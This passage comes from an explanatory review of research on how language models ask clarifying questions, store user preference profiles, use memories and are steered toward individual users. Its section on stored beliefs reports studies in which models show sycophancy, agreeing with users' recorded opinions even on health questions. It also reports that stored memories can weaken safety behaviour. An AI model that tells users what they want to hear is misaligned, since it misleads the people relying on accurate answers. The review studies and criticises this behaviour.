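The simplest remedy is to tell the model it can ask questions. Zhang and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B a system prompt that allowed it to ask questions when necessary, one at a time. The share of fully vague requests on which it asked a question rose from 2.0% to 47.2%, but the share of complete requests also rose, from 1.6% to about 42.8%. When only the task was missing, it asked 38.4% of the time, less often than for complete requests. The prompt made the model ask more often, but the model barely distinguished requests that needed a question from those that didn't. This was a single short prompt, however, and one that spelled out when to ask might work better.

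A model also has to know when to stop asking questions. Luo and colleagues paired each of 1,020 ambiguous requests with six kinds of simulated user. The model should answer the request if the user replies precisely or refuses to say more. It should ask again if the user's reply is vague, off topic, self-contradictory or false.

The researchers conclude that models tend to answer too early, and many of their results support this. All ten models made worse decisions on the second turn than on the first, and seven were at their worst on the third. With users who refused, though, the usual mistake was to keep asking, which seven models did more than half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right at least 94% of the time with users who were vague, off topic or contradictory, but only 14.5% of the time with those who refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right with only 36.8% of the users who had already given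 a precise reply. A model can therefore ask many questions while barely adjusting to what the user has just said.

Luo and colleagues improved these decisions without training by splitting them into steps. Their system, ClarifyAgent, lists what is known, missing or contradictory, infers the type of user, and then decides what to do. It raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen-2.5-7B from 57.9% to 88.0%, but it runs the model five times per turn. It also chooses from the same six types of user that the researchers used to generate the test, so it would probably do less well with real users, who are more varied.

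### Learning from simulated conversations

Training can change the model's default behaviour, but it needs a way to credit a question for the answer that results. The simplest way is to have the model hold many conversations with simulated users, then train it to imitate the most successful ones. Andukuri and colleagues introduced this method, STaR-GATE, in 2024. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), STaR-GATE scores a conversation by how probable it makes a reference answer. A question that brings out the right fact makes the reference answer more probable.

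In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) object that this selection wastes information. Suppose three conversations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the cut-off is 0.55. The model learns equally from the first two and nothing from the third, although the second and third are almost equally good. The paper's method keeps all three and weights each by its score.

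Training must also penalize questions. Almost any reply from the user makes a good answer slightly more likely, so without a penalty the model could go on asking forever. One solution is to multiply the answer's value by a discount, such as 0.9, for each question. In the back pain example, answering at once still scores 0.72, and asking one question first scores 0.93 × 0.9, or 0.84. If a second question would raise the answer's value to 0.97, the score would be 0.97 × 0.81, or 0.79, so the model does best to stop after one.

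Zhang, Knox and Choi kept the usual training on preferences but judged each clarifying question after users had replied to it. As Pranav M R and colleagues describe it, they simulate users who mean different things by the same ambiguous request. Each user replies to each candidate question, and the best question is the one that most helps the model work out what each user meant. For back pain, "Is this for you or for someone you treat?" would rank above "How long has it hurt?" because it distinguishes the patient from the therapist, which the second question may not do. The method covers only one clarifying question, so it can't teach a model to plan a series.

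CollabLLM, by Wu, Galley and colleagues, simulates how the conversation might continue and rewards the model for completing the task, for efficiency and for keeping the user engaged. Its developers also tested it with real people on open-ended writing tasks. But the training didn't carry over well to everyday requests. In VagueBench, the released model asked questions on only 4.4% of fully vague requests, compared with 1.2% for the model it was built from. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rate to the model's training on document editing, code and mathematics.

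Training can also reward the question itself. In *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a second language model scores each question for qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity, and the model being trained gets no reward for finishing the task. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on simulated restaurant, hotel and similar bookings rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. A simpler method that trained on pairs of successful and failed dialogues reached a 45.7% success rate, a difference within the margin of error.

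Those results provide little evidence about whether the model refrains from asking when it doesn't need to. The training dialogues were designed to need clarification, the reward doesn't penalize needless questions, and a model that reasons but doesn't ask gets at most partial credit for the format of its reply. Acikgoz and colleagues also took their training and test conversations from the same part of a public dataset, and they acknowledge that the model might learn to ask long or repetitive questions in other settings.

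### Comparing questions at the same point

A score for a whole conversation doesn't show which questions helped. If a model asks about the budget and then about something irrelevant, both questions get credit. Zhang and colleagues designed DialogGRPO to score each question separately. It adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at a problem and learns from how each one's score compares with the group's average.

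DialogGRPO first maps the conversations that could follow a request. Each point on the map is the information collected so far, and each question leads from one point to another. For example, the point "Palo Alto Japanese food" contains the city and the cuisine. A strong language model, GLM-5.1, proposes several questions, and the simulated user replies to each. GLM-5.1 is shown which items are missing, which helps it find good questions, but the model in training isn't. Asking about the budget and then the location leads to the same point as asking in the opposite order, so the program merges the two routes. A route ends when nothing is missing, when a language model judges that the system has enough information, or when it reaches a maximum length.

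Every question that brings in something new then gets two rewards:

immediate reward = α × (number of new items, up to a cap)

lookahead reward = average of (final coverage − λ × number of further questions)

The average covers a sample of routes starting from the point the question leads to. The constant α sets how much a new item counts, and λ is the penalty for each further question. A question that yields nothing new gets the average lookahead of the other questions at that point, minus λ for the wasted turn.

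If α is 0.1, λ is 0.05, and every route from the restaurant request ends with a coverage of 0.9, three candidate questions might compare as follows.

| Candidate question | New items | Immediate | Lookahead | Total | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of town, and what's the occasion? | 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.80 | 1.00 | +1.26 |
| What's your budget? | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.75 | 0.85 | −0.07 |
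| Do you like sushi? | 0 | 0 | none | 0.775 − 0.05 = 0.725 | −1.19 |

The relative score is the total minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The model learns to imitate every candidate, with a weight of e^(relative score / β). If β is 1, the weights are about 3.5 for the double question, 0.9 for the one about the budget and 0.3 for the useless one, so the model learns the double question nearly four times as strongly as the budget question. It also learns to imitate the useless question a little, because the weights are always positive.

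The researchers tested each reward by removing it. Without the lookahead reward, coverage on fully vague requests fell from 0.67 to 0.60, presumably because the model took whatever information it could get immediately and gave a worse final answer. Without the immediate reward, coverage on those requests hardly changed, but the model recovered slightly fewer items per question. That drop was larger on requests missing only the task, from 0.76 items per question to 0.68.

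All the simulated conversations take place before training, so the method takes much less computation than running a simulated user throughout training. One drawback, visible in the table, is that the method favours questions that ask for two things at once, because the penalty λ is the same for each turn, however much work the turn involves. People can find these questions harder to answer and may answer only one part.

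### Asking when it matters

The table compares versions of Qwen3.5-27B on VagueBench. "Planning" refers to Uncertainty of Thoughts, an earlier method in which a model plans its questions to reduce uncertainty. "Imitation" means training only on the best routes through DialogGRPO's map, similar to how STaR-GATE trains on its best conversations.

| Version | Asked on fully vague requests | Asked on complete requests | Coverage, fully vague | Coverage, complete |
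|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Prompt | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Planning | 62.4% | 56.4% | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Imitation | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| DialogGRPO | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Both trained versions ask questions when information is missing and mostly don't when it isn't, which neither the prompt nor the planning method achieves. Zhang and colleagues attribute this restraint to the comparison between candidate questions, arguing that when every candidate would gain little, the relative scores discourage asking. This seems inconsistent with the arithmetic, since subtracting the group's average removes any sign that the whole group is poor. Imitation alone also reduced needless questions to 6.4%. The training conversations, which show the model when to stop and answer, seem a more likely cause. Imitation also accounts for most of the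 gain in coverage, and the more elaborate scoring adds a few points.

Asking questions accounted for only part of the improvement. On complete requests, DialogGRPO's coverage rose by 0.16 even though the model hardly ever asked anything, apparently because it had also learned to write answers that keep closer to what the user said. A comparison on the older, smaller Llama-3.1-8B suggests the same. When only the task was missing, the DialogGRPO version asked 76.6% of the time and reached a coverage of 0.61, while CollabLLM asked 3.2% of the time and reached 0.59. The questions made more of a difference on fully vague requests, where DialogGRPO scored 0.49 and CollabLLM 0.37.

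The trained Qwen model recovers 0.87 missing items per question. A fully vague request lacks about five, so recovering them all at that rate would take five or six questions, which is a lot for someone looking for dinner. VagueBench also treats every missing item as equally important, so its scores don't reflect a question's value of information.

The habit of asking questions carried over only partly to other tests. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions with several possible meanings, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous ones, up from 1.1%. A model that asks readily could press people for personal information it doesn't need. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers limit what a model may ask for, check its questions on sensitive subjects and give users a clear way to decline.

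### Asking well and answering badly

Asking a good question helps only if the model can use the reply. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) trained two small models on conversations about company accounts. In one conversation, the user asks for the percentage change in net sales without naming a product. The assistant asks which product, and the user replies "Frozen Kefir." The assistant then has to connect this reply with the earlier question, find sales of 1,434 and 1,617 (in thousands of dollars) in a table, and calculate the increase of 12.76%.

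Before training, the models almost never asked a question when they should have. After training, Llama-3-8B asked on 68% of ambiguous turns and Qwen2.5-7B on 71%. But when they did, their final answers were right only 28% and 18% of the time, so they handled just 19% and 13% of ambiguous turns successfully.

Su and Healey's figures don't quite establish their conclusion that the main difficulty is interpreting the user's reply. The simulated user replied "irrelevant" to any question that differed in meaning from the expected one, so some of the wrong answers came after the model had asked the wrong question. The models were also poor at the subject itself, answering correctly only 38% and 36% of the time when the request was clear and they rightly answered at once. Larger models might do better at the arithmetic. In any case, a developer who measured only how often a model asks questions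 would have counted this training as a success.

### Users who say less

The simulated user in VagueBench answers every matching question with exactly the missing fact, and it never loses patience or changes its mind. Zhang and colleagues accept that this probably makes their results an upper limit on what the method can do.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tested how agents handle simulated shop customers and travel bookings when less of the user's reply gets through. In the hardest condition, they replaced each sentence of the customer's replies with "inaudible" 40% of the time, and the customer didn't know anything was missing. The success rate of a model trained with fully informative customers fell from 53.9% to 41.2% in the shop and from 85.5% to 74.6% on bookings.

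Training with the same incomplete replies didn't reliably help. When tested with incomplete replies, a model trained on them succeeded 39.2% of the time in the shop and 74.8% on bookings, about the same as the model trained with informative customers. Training also doesn't fully explain the weakness, since the untrained model lost 14.7 points in the shop, slightly more than the trained one.

The agents needed to know which missing fact still mattered to the task, not just ask more often. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a gap, but changed the success rate by less than two points in either direction. The researchers then examined 150 moments in the booking conversations when something important seemed to have been lost. Restoring the lost reply raised success by 11 points. A single request to repeat it, made at that moment, recovered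 41% of this gain, or 25% in the 105 cases that passed a later check. Asking after every gap recovered only 12%.

Their own method, STAGPO, has the agent write a private note before each action, listing what the task requires, what is still missing and what it has tried. Training then compares turns from different conversations whose notes describe the same situation, much as DialogGRPO compares questions at the same point on its map. With incomplete replies, this raised booking success from 74.8% to 81.5% for the larger of two small models. In the shop, STAGPO beat the next-best method by only one point with the larger model, which could be chance. The word "inaudible" also marks where something is missing, while a real customer who forgets to mention a budget leaves no such sign.

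Pranav M R and colleagues made their simulated users less obliging in a different way, by letting some of them run out of patience without warning. The task was to write a description for an image generator. Their program takes a detailed description, hides some of the details, choosing the important ones more often, and rewards the model for the share it recovers:

recovered share = (weight of the hidden details recovered) / (weight of all hidden details)

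The weights can reflect how much each detail matters. In a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, for example, the table matters more than the food. But weighting all details equally ranked the models in the same order, so the researchers reported that simpler figure.

They then ran a preregistered test of the trained model, a version of Qwen3-8B, with 76 people in 456 sessions. The participants wrote their own requests and decided when to stop. Compared with the untrained model, the trained one helped them get significantly closer to a reference image, with fewer questions and in less time. This is better evidence than any simulation could give that training can make questions more useful to people. But the researchers had given the participants a picture to match, so they already knew what to describe. People who are still working out what they want may be harder to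 help.

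## Turning answers into a steering prompt

A user's reply influences the rest of a conversation because it stays in the transcript, which the model processes again at every turn. To use the reply in later conversations, the system has to save what it learned in a preference profile. When a new request arrives, the system selects the relevant entries and gives them to the model as a steering prompt.

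### Writing the entry

Suppose the patient with back pain says he hurt himself lifting boxes on Saturday. The system offers to explain the likely causes, and he replies, "Just tell me what to do, I'm picking up the kids in ten minutes." The system could record this reply well or badly.

| | Profile entry |
|---|---|
| Poor | Dislikes detail. |
| Better | For advice on his own back pain, wants the next steps before any explanation. Evidence: said so once, on 3 March, when he had ten minutes. Unknown for other subjects, or when he has more time. |

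The poor entry turns a hurried remark into a permanent trait. A month later, the patient may ask about the risks of an operation, and the model would follow the entry and give him a short answer, even though he has all evening to read a long one. The better entry states its scope, which lets the model avoid applying it to the question about the operation. It also gives its evidence, so anyone checking the profile can see that the entry rests on a single remark.

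Even a good entry may not fit the user's current situation. In *Know You Before You Speak*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who says he has been taking a new medication for two weeks. He may be worried about side effects, pleased with his progress or thinking of stopping, and each calls for a different response. An entry about how much detail he likes doesn't help the model tell which of these is true.

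### Choosing entries for a request

In *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, PersonalAgent, to keep a user profile and choose preferences from it. At each turn of a conversation, PersonalAgent receives the user's latest message and the current profile, but not the earlier transcript, and adds any preference the message reveals. The profile has 11 main categories and over 300 subcategories, which the researchers derived from a million real conversations with language models. During training, another model rewarded profile entries that were complete, informative, consistent and free of invented details.

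When a request arrives, PersonalAgent works out which preferences would matter for the answer, then searches the user's profile for them. For a question about back pain, it might look for how much the user knows about medicine and how much time he has for exercise. If it finds nothing suitable, it asks him. Starting from the request should make the model less likely to use an entry just because it is in the profile.

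The researchers tested this on conversations whose profiles lacked information the request called for. PersonalAgent was right 68.4% of the time, compared with 34.7% for the model it was built from and 54.2% for the best alternative. It had trained on other conversations from the same collection, which probably helped.

### Keeping a preference through a long conversation

Preferences that a user reveals early can lose their influence as the conversation goes on. One test of PersonalAgent measured this by inserting about 3,000 tokens of irrelevant dialogue into conversations from another benchmark, PrefEval. The untrained model then identified the relevant preference 61.9% of the time. Reminding it to consider the user's preferences raised this to 68.5%, and retrieving the five most relevant passages did about as well. PersonalAgent reached 78.8%. Some of its errors may be unrelated to the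 conversation's length, because the users only hinted at their preferences and the model could have failed to infer them in the first place.

A profile can also change too easily. In persona drift, the system gradually replaces what it correctly learned about a user with conclusions from passing remarks. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CORE, which decides separately for each part of the profile whether to commit new evidence, defer it or ignore it. If the patient asks for effect sizes because his sister wants them, CORE should ignore the request when updating his profile. If he says he might like to see some figures, CORE should defer and can ask him what he means. If he says "From now on, include the figures", it should commit the change.

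CORE stores each preference as a set of probabilities. To update the probability of a value v, it calculates

new weight of v = (old probability of v) × e^(g × evidence for v)

and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The number g, between 0 and 1, controls how far the evidence can move the profile. It is 0 unless CORE commits. When CORE does commit, g depends on how relevant and clear the evidence is, how much it conflicts with the profile, and how confident the profile already was.

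Suppose the patient's profile gives plain answers a probability of 0.9 and technical ones 0.1, and the question he asks for his sister scores 2 as evidence for technical and 0 for plain. With g at 1, that question raises the probability of technical to 0.45, and a second one like it raises it to 0.86, which reverses his profile. With g at 0.2, the first question raises the probability only to 0.14.

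The researchers tested CORE on simulated conversations that establish a preference, then introduce ambiguous remarks, then apply pressure, such as an appeal to authority or false urgency. CORE scored 80.8 for recalling the preferences and 76.4 for resisting the pressure, while the best competing method scored 71.9 and 66.1. CORE wrongly committed 20.9% of the time when the pressure came before any preference was established, compared with 11.6% afterwards, so a new user's profile is the easiest to distort.

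The researchers acknowledge that CORE's caution also has a drawback. When a user's tastes have changed but the user mentions it only in passing, the profile may take a long time to reflect the change. Deferred evidence doesn't accumulate, because CORE keeps no separate record of it. The patient could hint in five different conversations that he wants more figures, and CORE might treat each hint as the first.

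### Who writes the prompt

With custom instructions, the user writes the steering prompt and the assistant adds it to every new conversation. The user knows exactly what it contains, and the system doesn't have to infer their preferences. But people often leave out preferences that they would recognise in an example, as the 2023 interviews with GPT-4 showed. They also tend not to specify when an instruction applies. "Keep it short", written with recipes in mind, would also shorten the answer about the operation.

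A model can instead summarise past conversations, which takes no effort from the user. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all keep memories this way. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT may extract memories at each turn and Claude at the end of each session. System prompts that outsiders have extracted from these assistants suggest that they usually load a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. If so, they don't select memories for each request, and the model has to ignore the irrelevant ones.

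A system can also rewrite each request before the assistant receives it. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes PPOpt, which infers a profile from past conversations and uses it to reword the new request. "How do you treat lower back pain?" might become "In plain words, what can I do this week for a back I strained lifting boxes?" PPOpt doesn't change the assistant, so it works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

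Because real conversations are private and hard to collect, Ma and colleagues trained PPOpt on conversations with simulated users. A separate language model adds noise to these conversations, such as spelling mistakes. Training counts a request as a failure if the simulated user then asks a follow-up, and as a success if the conversation ends. The researchers report that PPOpt outperformed competing methods on both simulated and real data. But real people also ask follow-ups because an answer interested them, and leave because they have given up, so their behaviour would be a less reliable signal. Rewriting a request can also change its meaning, and users can't object if they never see the new wording.

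The user needs a way to correct the prompt, whoever writes it. Zhang and colleagues, who developed CORE, recommend letting people inspect, correct and delete what a system has stored about them, or opt out. An assistant could also mention when it uses a stored entry, for example by telling the patient that it kept the answer short because he was in a hurry last time. He can then judge the entry by its effect, which is easier than reading a list of memories and guessing what each might do.

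### Training a model to follow the prompt

A steering prompt only helps if the model follows it. In early experiments for *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) found that open models were poor at following such prompts. They suspected that the models had never learned to adapt to different system messages because their training had mostly used one generic message, such as "You are a helpful assistant".

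They addressed this by training on many different system messages. They took about 66,000 requests from existing datasets and had GPT-4 Turbo write three sets of preferences for each. Every set covered style, the reader's background knowledge, and what counts as informative and as harmless. GPT-4 Turbo then turned each set into a system message and wrote an answer to match, which produced about 197,000 examples. In one example, the request is for a Python function that shows which of two strings is longer. The system message describes a mentor who likes to present several solutions to a problem and whose audience knows basic programming, so the answer gives more than one version of the function.

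The researchers trained the open model Mistral 7B on these examples and called the result Janus. They tested it on 921 combinations of a request and a new system message. Human judges rated Janus's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 66.4% of the time and those of the standard instruction-trained Mistral 7B 75.2% of the time. Janus also did at least as well as the similarly sized Llama 3 8B Instruct on three tests of general helpfulness, so learning to follow individual preferences didn't make it less helpful overall.

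The comparison with GPT-4 makes Janus look somewhat better than it is. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all of Janus's training answers, and a commercial model helped write the test's system messages, reference answers and scoring guides, so the test probably resembled the training data. The judges applied the scoring guides rather than their own preferences. The result is good evidence that a small model can learn to follow a detailed description of a user, but it doesn't show that the answers would satisfy the person described.

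Someone has to supply Janus with the description. Later methods, including those behind PersonalAgent, CORE and PPOpt, also train a model to work out the description from the conversation.

### Steering without a prompt

A steering prompt changes the text a model receives, while activation steering changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes the text. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) used activation steering to adjust a chatbot's responses to preferences such as how much a user wants to spend.

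To find the adjustment for cost, they had GPT-4o write answers for people who want luxury and for people on a budget. They ran both sets through the model and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart from the activations alone. The classifier's coefficients give a direction, v, that points from budget towards luxury. While the model answers a new request, the program adds this direction to the activations h in selected layers:

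steered h = h + d × v

The strength d is positive for luxury and negative for budget. A larger d has a stronger effect, but the text deteriorates beyond a point that varies between models. The method needs direct access to the model's activations, so the researchers used five open models with between 1.6 billion and 9 billion parameters.

Steering can also weaken the effect of what the user says. Adding a statement about budget or luxury to requests significantly changed how the answers handled cost in only one of the five steered models, Gemma 2 9B. The researchers chose that model for their user study because people need to be able to overrule a setting that doesn't suit them.

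Fourteen people each tried four chatbots. One had no steering, so users could influence it only through their messages. The second had a slider for the steering strength, and the third asked users to choose between pairs of answers before the conversation started. The last adjusted the strength itself whenever a message suggested that the user was dissatisfied. Participants first rated their own preferences, then used each chatbot for a different task, such as choosing a gift or planning a trip to Paris. The researchers measured the preference expressed in each answer by comparing it with Yelp reviews of, for example, cheap and expensive places.

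| Chatbot | Setting pointed the same way as the user's stated preference | Correlation between stated preference and answers |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 0.03 |
| Slider | 86% | 0.46 |
| Paired answers | 86% | 0.59 |
| Automatic | 57% | 0.14 |

The highest correlation may have little to do with steering. For the chatbot with paired answers, steering strength barely correlated with the preference expressed in the answers (0.04), so the match with users' preferences probably came from something else, such as their messages. One participant ended up with a strong budget setting and then asked for diamond studs. The slider is better evidence for steering because its settings correlated with both the users' preferences and the answers. But these correlations count each message as a separate observation, although there were only 14 participants.

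Bo and colleagues also didn't make the most useful comparison, which is between the slider and a steering prompt such as "This user prefers inexpensive gifts". The prompt might have worked as well. They had also decided in advance that cost mattered for gifts, whereas in ordinary use a system has to work out which preferences are relevant before it can adjust any of them.

Of the three steered chatbots, six participants were most likely to use the slider version again, five the automatic version and three the paired-answers version. On average, people rated the slider version about the same as the chatbot without steering, and only the paired-answers version scored significantly higher for satisfaction. People rated their favourite steered chatbot well above the unsteered one, but the highest of three ratings will often be higher than a single rating by chance.

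In the interviews, many participants wanted to see and change what a chatbot had learned about them, but one found the percentages overwhelming and ignored them. Another didn't want a question from a month ago to affect today's conversation. Text suits these wishes better than a number, because a written profile entry can include limits, such as applying only to gifts or only until the end of the month.

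### Memories in the wrong place

Over-personalisation means using facts about a user where they don't belong or make the answer worse. For example, suppose the patient once told the assistant that he failed his school exams. The assistant would be over-personalising if it brought this up when he asked about his back, or simplified its answer because of it.

*PersistBench* measures this kind of leakage with 200 test cases. Another 200 test whether a model defers to a user's stored beliefs, and 100 test whether it uses relevant memories. Each case has a request and between 4 and 16 memories. A language model scores the answers, and it ranked the models much as human judges did. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% on the leakage cases, 97.8% on the deference cases and 16.5% on the relevant-memory cases. The following six models were all released by the end of 2025.

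| Model | Leakage | Deference to stored beliefs | Failure to use relevant memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 91.0% | 100% | 12.0% |

These rates don't describe ordinary conversations, because Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find cases that made models fail. People then checked that the cases were realistic. In the leakage and deference tests, each model also answered every case three times, and a single bad answer counted as a failure. A model with a leakage rate of 53% therefore gives a bad answer between 22% and 53% of the time. The median deference rate implies a bad answer at least 72% of the time.

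The memories seem to cause the leakage. When the researchers swapped memories between cases at random, failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their original level. Memories about education leaked most often into questions about health, in 61% of cases. Shared wording was a common trigger, and some models applied the user's traits to other people mentioned in the request.

A system can reduce leakage by withholding memories that don't resemble the request. In one test, researchers gave each memory and request an embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and left out memories whose similarity to the request fell below a threshold. At a threshold of 60%, leakage fell from 50% to 0%, but the system's rate of failing to use relevant memories rose from 20% to 97%, so the result was little different from turning memory off. When a language model chose the memories instead,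 leakage fell from 50% to 31% and the failure rate for relevant memories rose from 19% to 27%.

Partitioned memory keeps all the information but groups it under headings. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort each user's memories into 11 areas of life, such as health, employment and finance, and tested seven models on *PersistBench*. The patient's injury would appear under "Health" and his exams under "Education", and the model would receive both. This reduced leakage by an average of 5.7 points from about 56%. Letting the sorting model add its own headings, such as "Family", reduced it by 8.8 points. With these added headings, leakage fell in all seven models, and they used relevant memories slightly more often than before. Dividing each heading into subheadings reduced leakage by only 4.2 points.

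The improvement is modest, but the method requires no retraining and deletes no memories. It works best when a memory clearly belongs in one category. The memory that the patient can't sit for long because of his back could go under health or employment. If it's put in the wrong one, it may be hidden when he asks about a new desk job or come up when he doesn't need it. Hannoon and colleagues also point out that their test cases had at most 16 memories, while a long-term user might accumulate hundreds.

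Instructions in the system prompt can also help. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several such instructions on five models. Telling the models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced leakage and deference, but made them neglect useful memories. The best compromise came from a program that repeatedly revised the instructions based on examples of failures. The final instructions told models to judge how relevant each memory was and not to treat a user's opinions as facts. Hannoon and colleagues found that adding partitions to such instructions reduced leakage slightly further.

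### Agreeing with what the user believes

Suppose the patient's profile records that he believes in bed rest, and he asks which treatments for back pain research supports. The answer should be the same whatever he believes. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and a profile makes this easier by supplying their opinions in advance. In *PersistBench*, sycophancy was common even on health questions, with an average failure rate of 89%.

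Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence from real users in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They collected two weeks of interactions from 38 people and tested how models responded with and without this context. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in excessive agreement, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable when the added context was synthetic and unrelated to the user, so the profile's content is only part of the explanation. Models reflected a user's viewpoint more only when they could infer it accurately, which means a better profile can make this problem worse.

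Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* that stored memories can also weaken safety behaviour, because harmless facts about a user can make a harmful request look innocent.

The remedies for leakage do little about sycophancy. Partitioning lowered the failure rate only from 96.5% to around 95%, and having a language model select the memories barely changed it. This makes sense, because the patient's belief in bed rest belongs under "Health" and resembles his question, so a system that selects memories by topic will include it. The strict similarity threshold reduced sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but only by removing nearly all the useful memories as well.

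Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that the most effective approach is to avoid storing such memories or reusing them indiscriminately. The patient's profile would then include his injury and his wish for plain language, but not his opinion of bed rest. The assistant would have no opinion to agree with, but it also wouldn't know that he might be lying in bed and needs to hear why he should get up.

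## Using what is known about similar users

A preference profile holds only what a user has revealed, which for most people isn't much. After five questions, a system may have data on roughly a third of the features that matter for an answer and have to guess the rest. Collaborative filtering fills the gaps with data from similar users. If a thousand earlier users answered five questions each, the system has 5,000 answers to draw on.

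A shop can compare customers by their purchases because many buy the same books. Users of a language model rarely receive the same answer, so the developer has to compare them by other information, such as what they write, which answers they choose or what they say about their preferences.

### What one reply implies

Suppose half the users of a statistics assistant are learners and half are practitioners. Among earlier users, 80% of learners and 20% of practitioners wanted worked examples, and 90% of learners and 30% of practitioners wanted technical terms defined. A new user's type is unknown, so the chance that they want definitions is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

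The system asks about worked examples, and the user says yes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the user is a learner rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and the chance that they want definitions rises to

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

If the user had said no, the two figures would have fallen to 0.2 and 0.42. The calculation assumes that the two preferences are connected only through the user's type, so that learners who like examples are no keener on definitions than other learners.

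If the system adds definitions for everyone who said yes, it will be wrong for 22% of them. Out of 100 such users, 80 are learners, and 8 of these don't want definitions. The other 20 are practitioners, and 14 of these don't want them. Practitioners are a fifth of the group but receive nearly two thirds of the unwanted definitions.

The inference is still useful. With no information, the best policy is to give everyone definitions, which is wrong for 40% of users. After asking about examples, the system can give definitions only to those who said yes, which is wrong for 32%. Asking directly about definitions would reveal each user's preference, but it would correct a mistake for only 22% of those who said yes to examples, so the system may do better to ask them about something else.

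### Finding similar users

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation with Collaborative Filtering for Personalized Text Generation*, Shi, Zang and colleagues (2025) compare users by their writing. Their system, CFRAG, gives a language model documents from the user's own history and from the histories of similar users.

Nobody has labelled which users are similar, so CFRAG learns this from altered copies of each user's history. One alteration keeps a continuous stretch of 70% of the documents, another hides 30% of them, and a third shuffles a stretch of 30%. A small neural network turns each altered history into a user embedding. Training pulls together the embeddings of two copies of the same history and pushes apart the embeddings of different users. CFRAG can then compare any two users by the angle between their embeddings.

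For each request, CFRAG takes between two and six histories, including the user's own, and finds five promising documents in each. It scores a document by

(1 − α) × (match with the request) + α × (match with the user)

where α sets how much the user's tastes count. A second model narrows the candidates down to five, which go into the prompt. To train both steps, the researchers gave the language model one document at a time and measured how close its output came to what the user had really written. Documents that helped then received higher scores.

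The researchers tested CFRAG on six tasks from LaMP, a benchmark built from people's own reviews, headlines, tweets and similar records. With Llama 3 8B, using similar users raised accuracy at tagging films from 49.4% to 53.4% and cut the average error in predicting a user's product ratings from 0.34 to 0.28 on a five-point scale. Choosing similar users by a plain average of their documents' embeddings hardly reduced the rating error, so training the system to choose them mattered. In a comparison on two of the tasks, histories from random users gave the worst results.

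These tests measure how well the model imitates what people wrote, not how well it serves them. In the paper's main example, the model writes a headline for a text that refers to "she" and "his". The user's own articles identify "she" as Hillary Clinton, and similar users' articles identify "his" as Donald Trump. The similar users' articles supply a fact about the story, which may help the model even without any information about the user's preferences.

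A system can use the preferences of a community that a user belongs to instead of comparing individual users. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) puts the name of a Reddit forum in front of each question when training a model. Its dataset contains about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 forums. In each pair, the preferred comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other, although it was posted later and had less time to collect them. The forum's name matters because similar questions can call for different answers in different forums. For example, people on r/AskHistorians expect detailed answers with sources, while r/History has no rule requiring them.

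The forum's name improved the accuracy of reward models by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with the largest gain in forums about gender and sexuality. These gains are small, perhaps because the question often reveals its forum. The effect on the answers was clearer. Human annotators and automated measures both preferred answers from the model that received the right forum's name, and a wrong name made the answers worse. The method needs no personal history, but it treats everyone in a forum alike, and the upvotes reflect only the people who vote.

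### Placing a user among others

Choices between answers are more direct evidence of preferences than documents or forum membership. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) use such choices in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. The training data for their method, VPL, must group choices by person but need not identify anyone.

VPL uses an encoder and a reward model. The encoder takes a few of one person's choices and produces a range of plausible values for z, a list of numbers that represents what those choices have in common. The reward model scores answers for a given value of z, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into the probability that the person prefers one answer to another.

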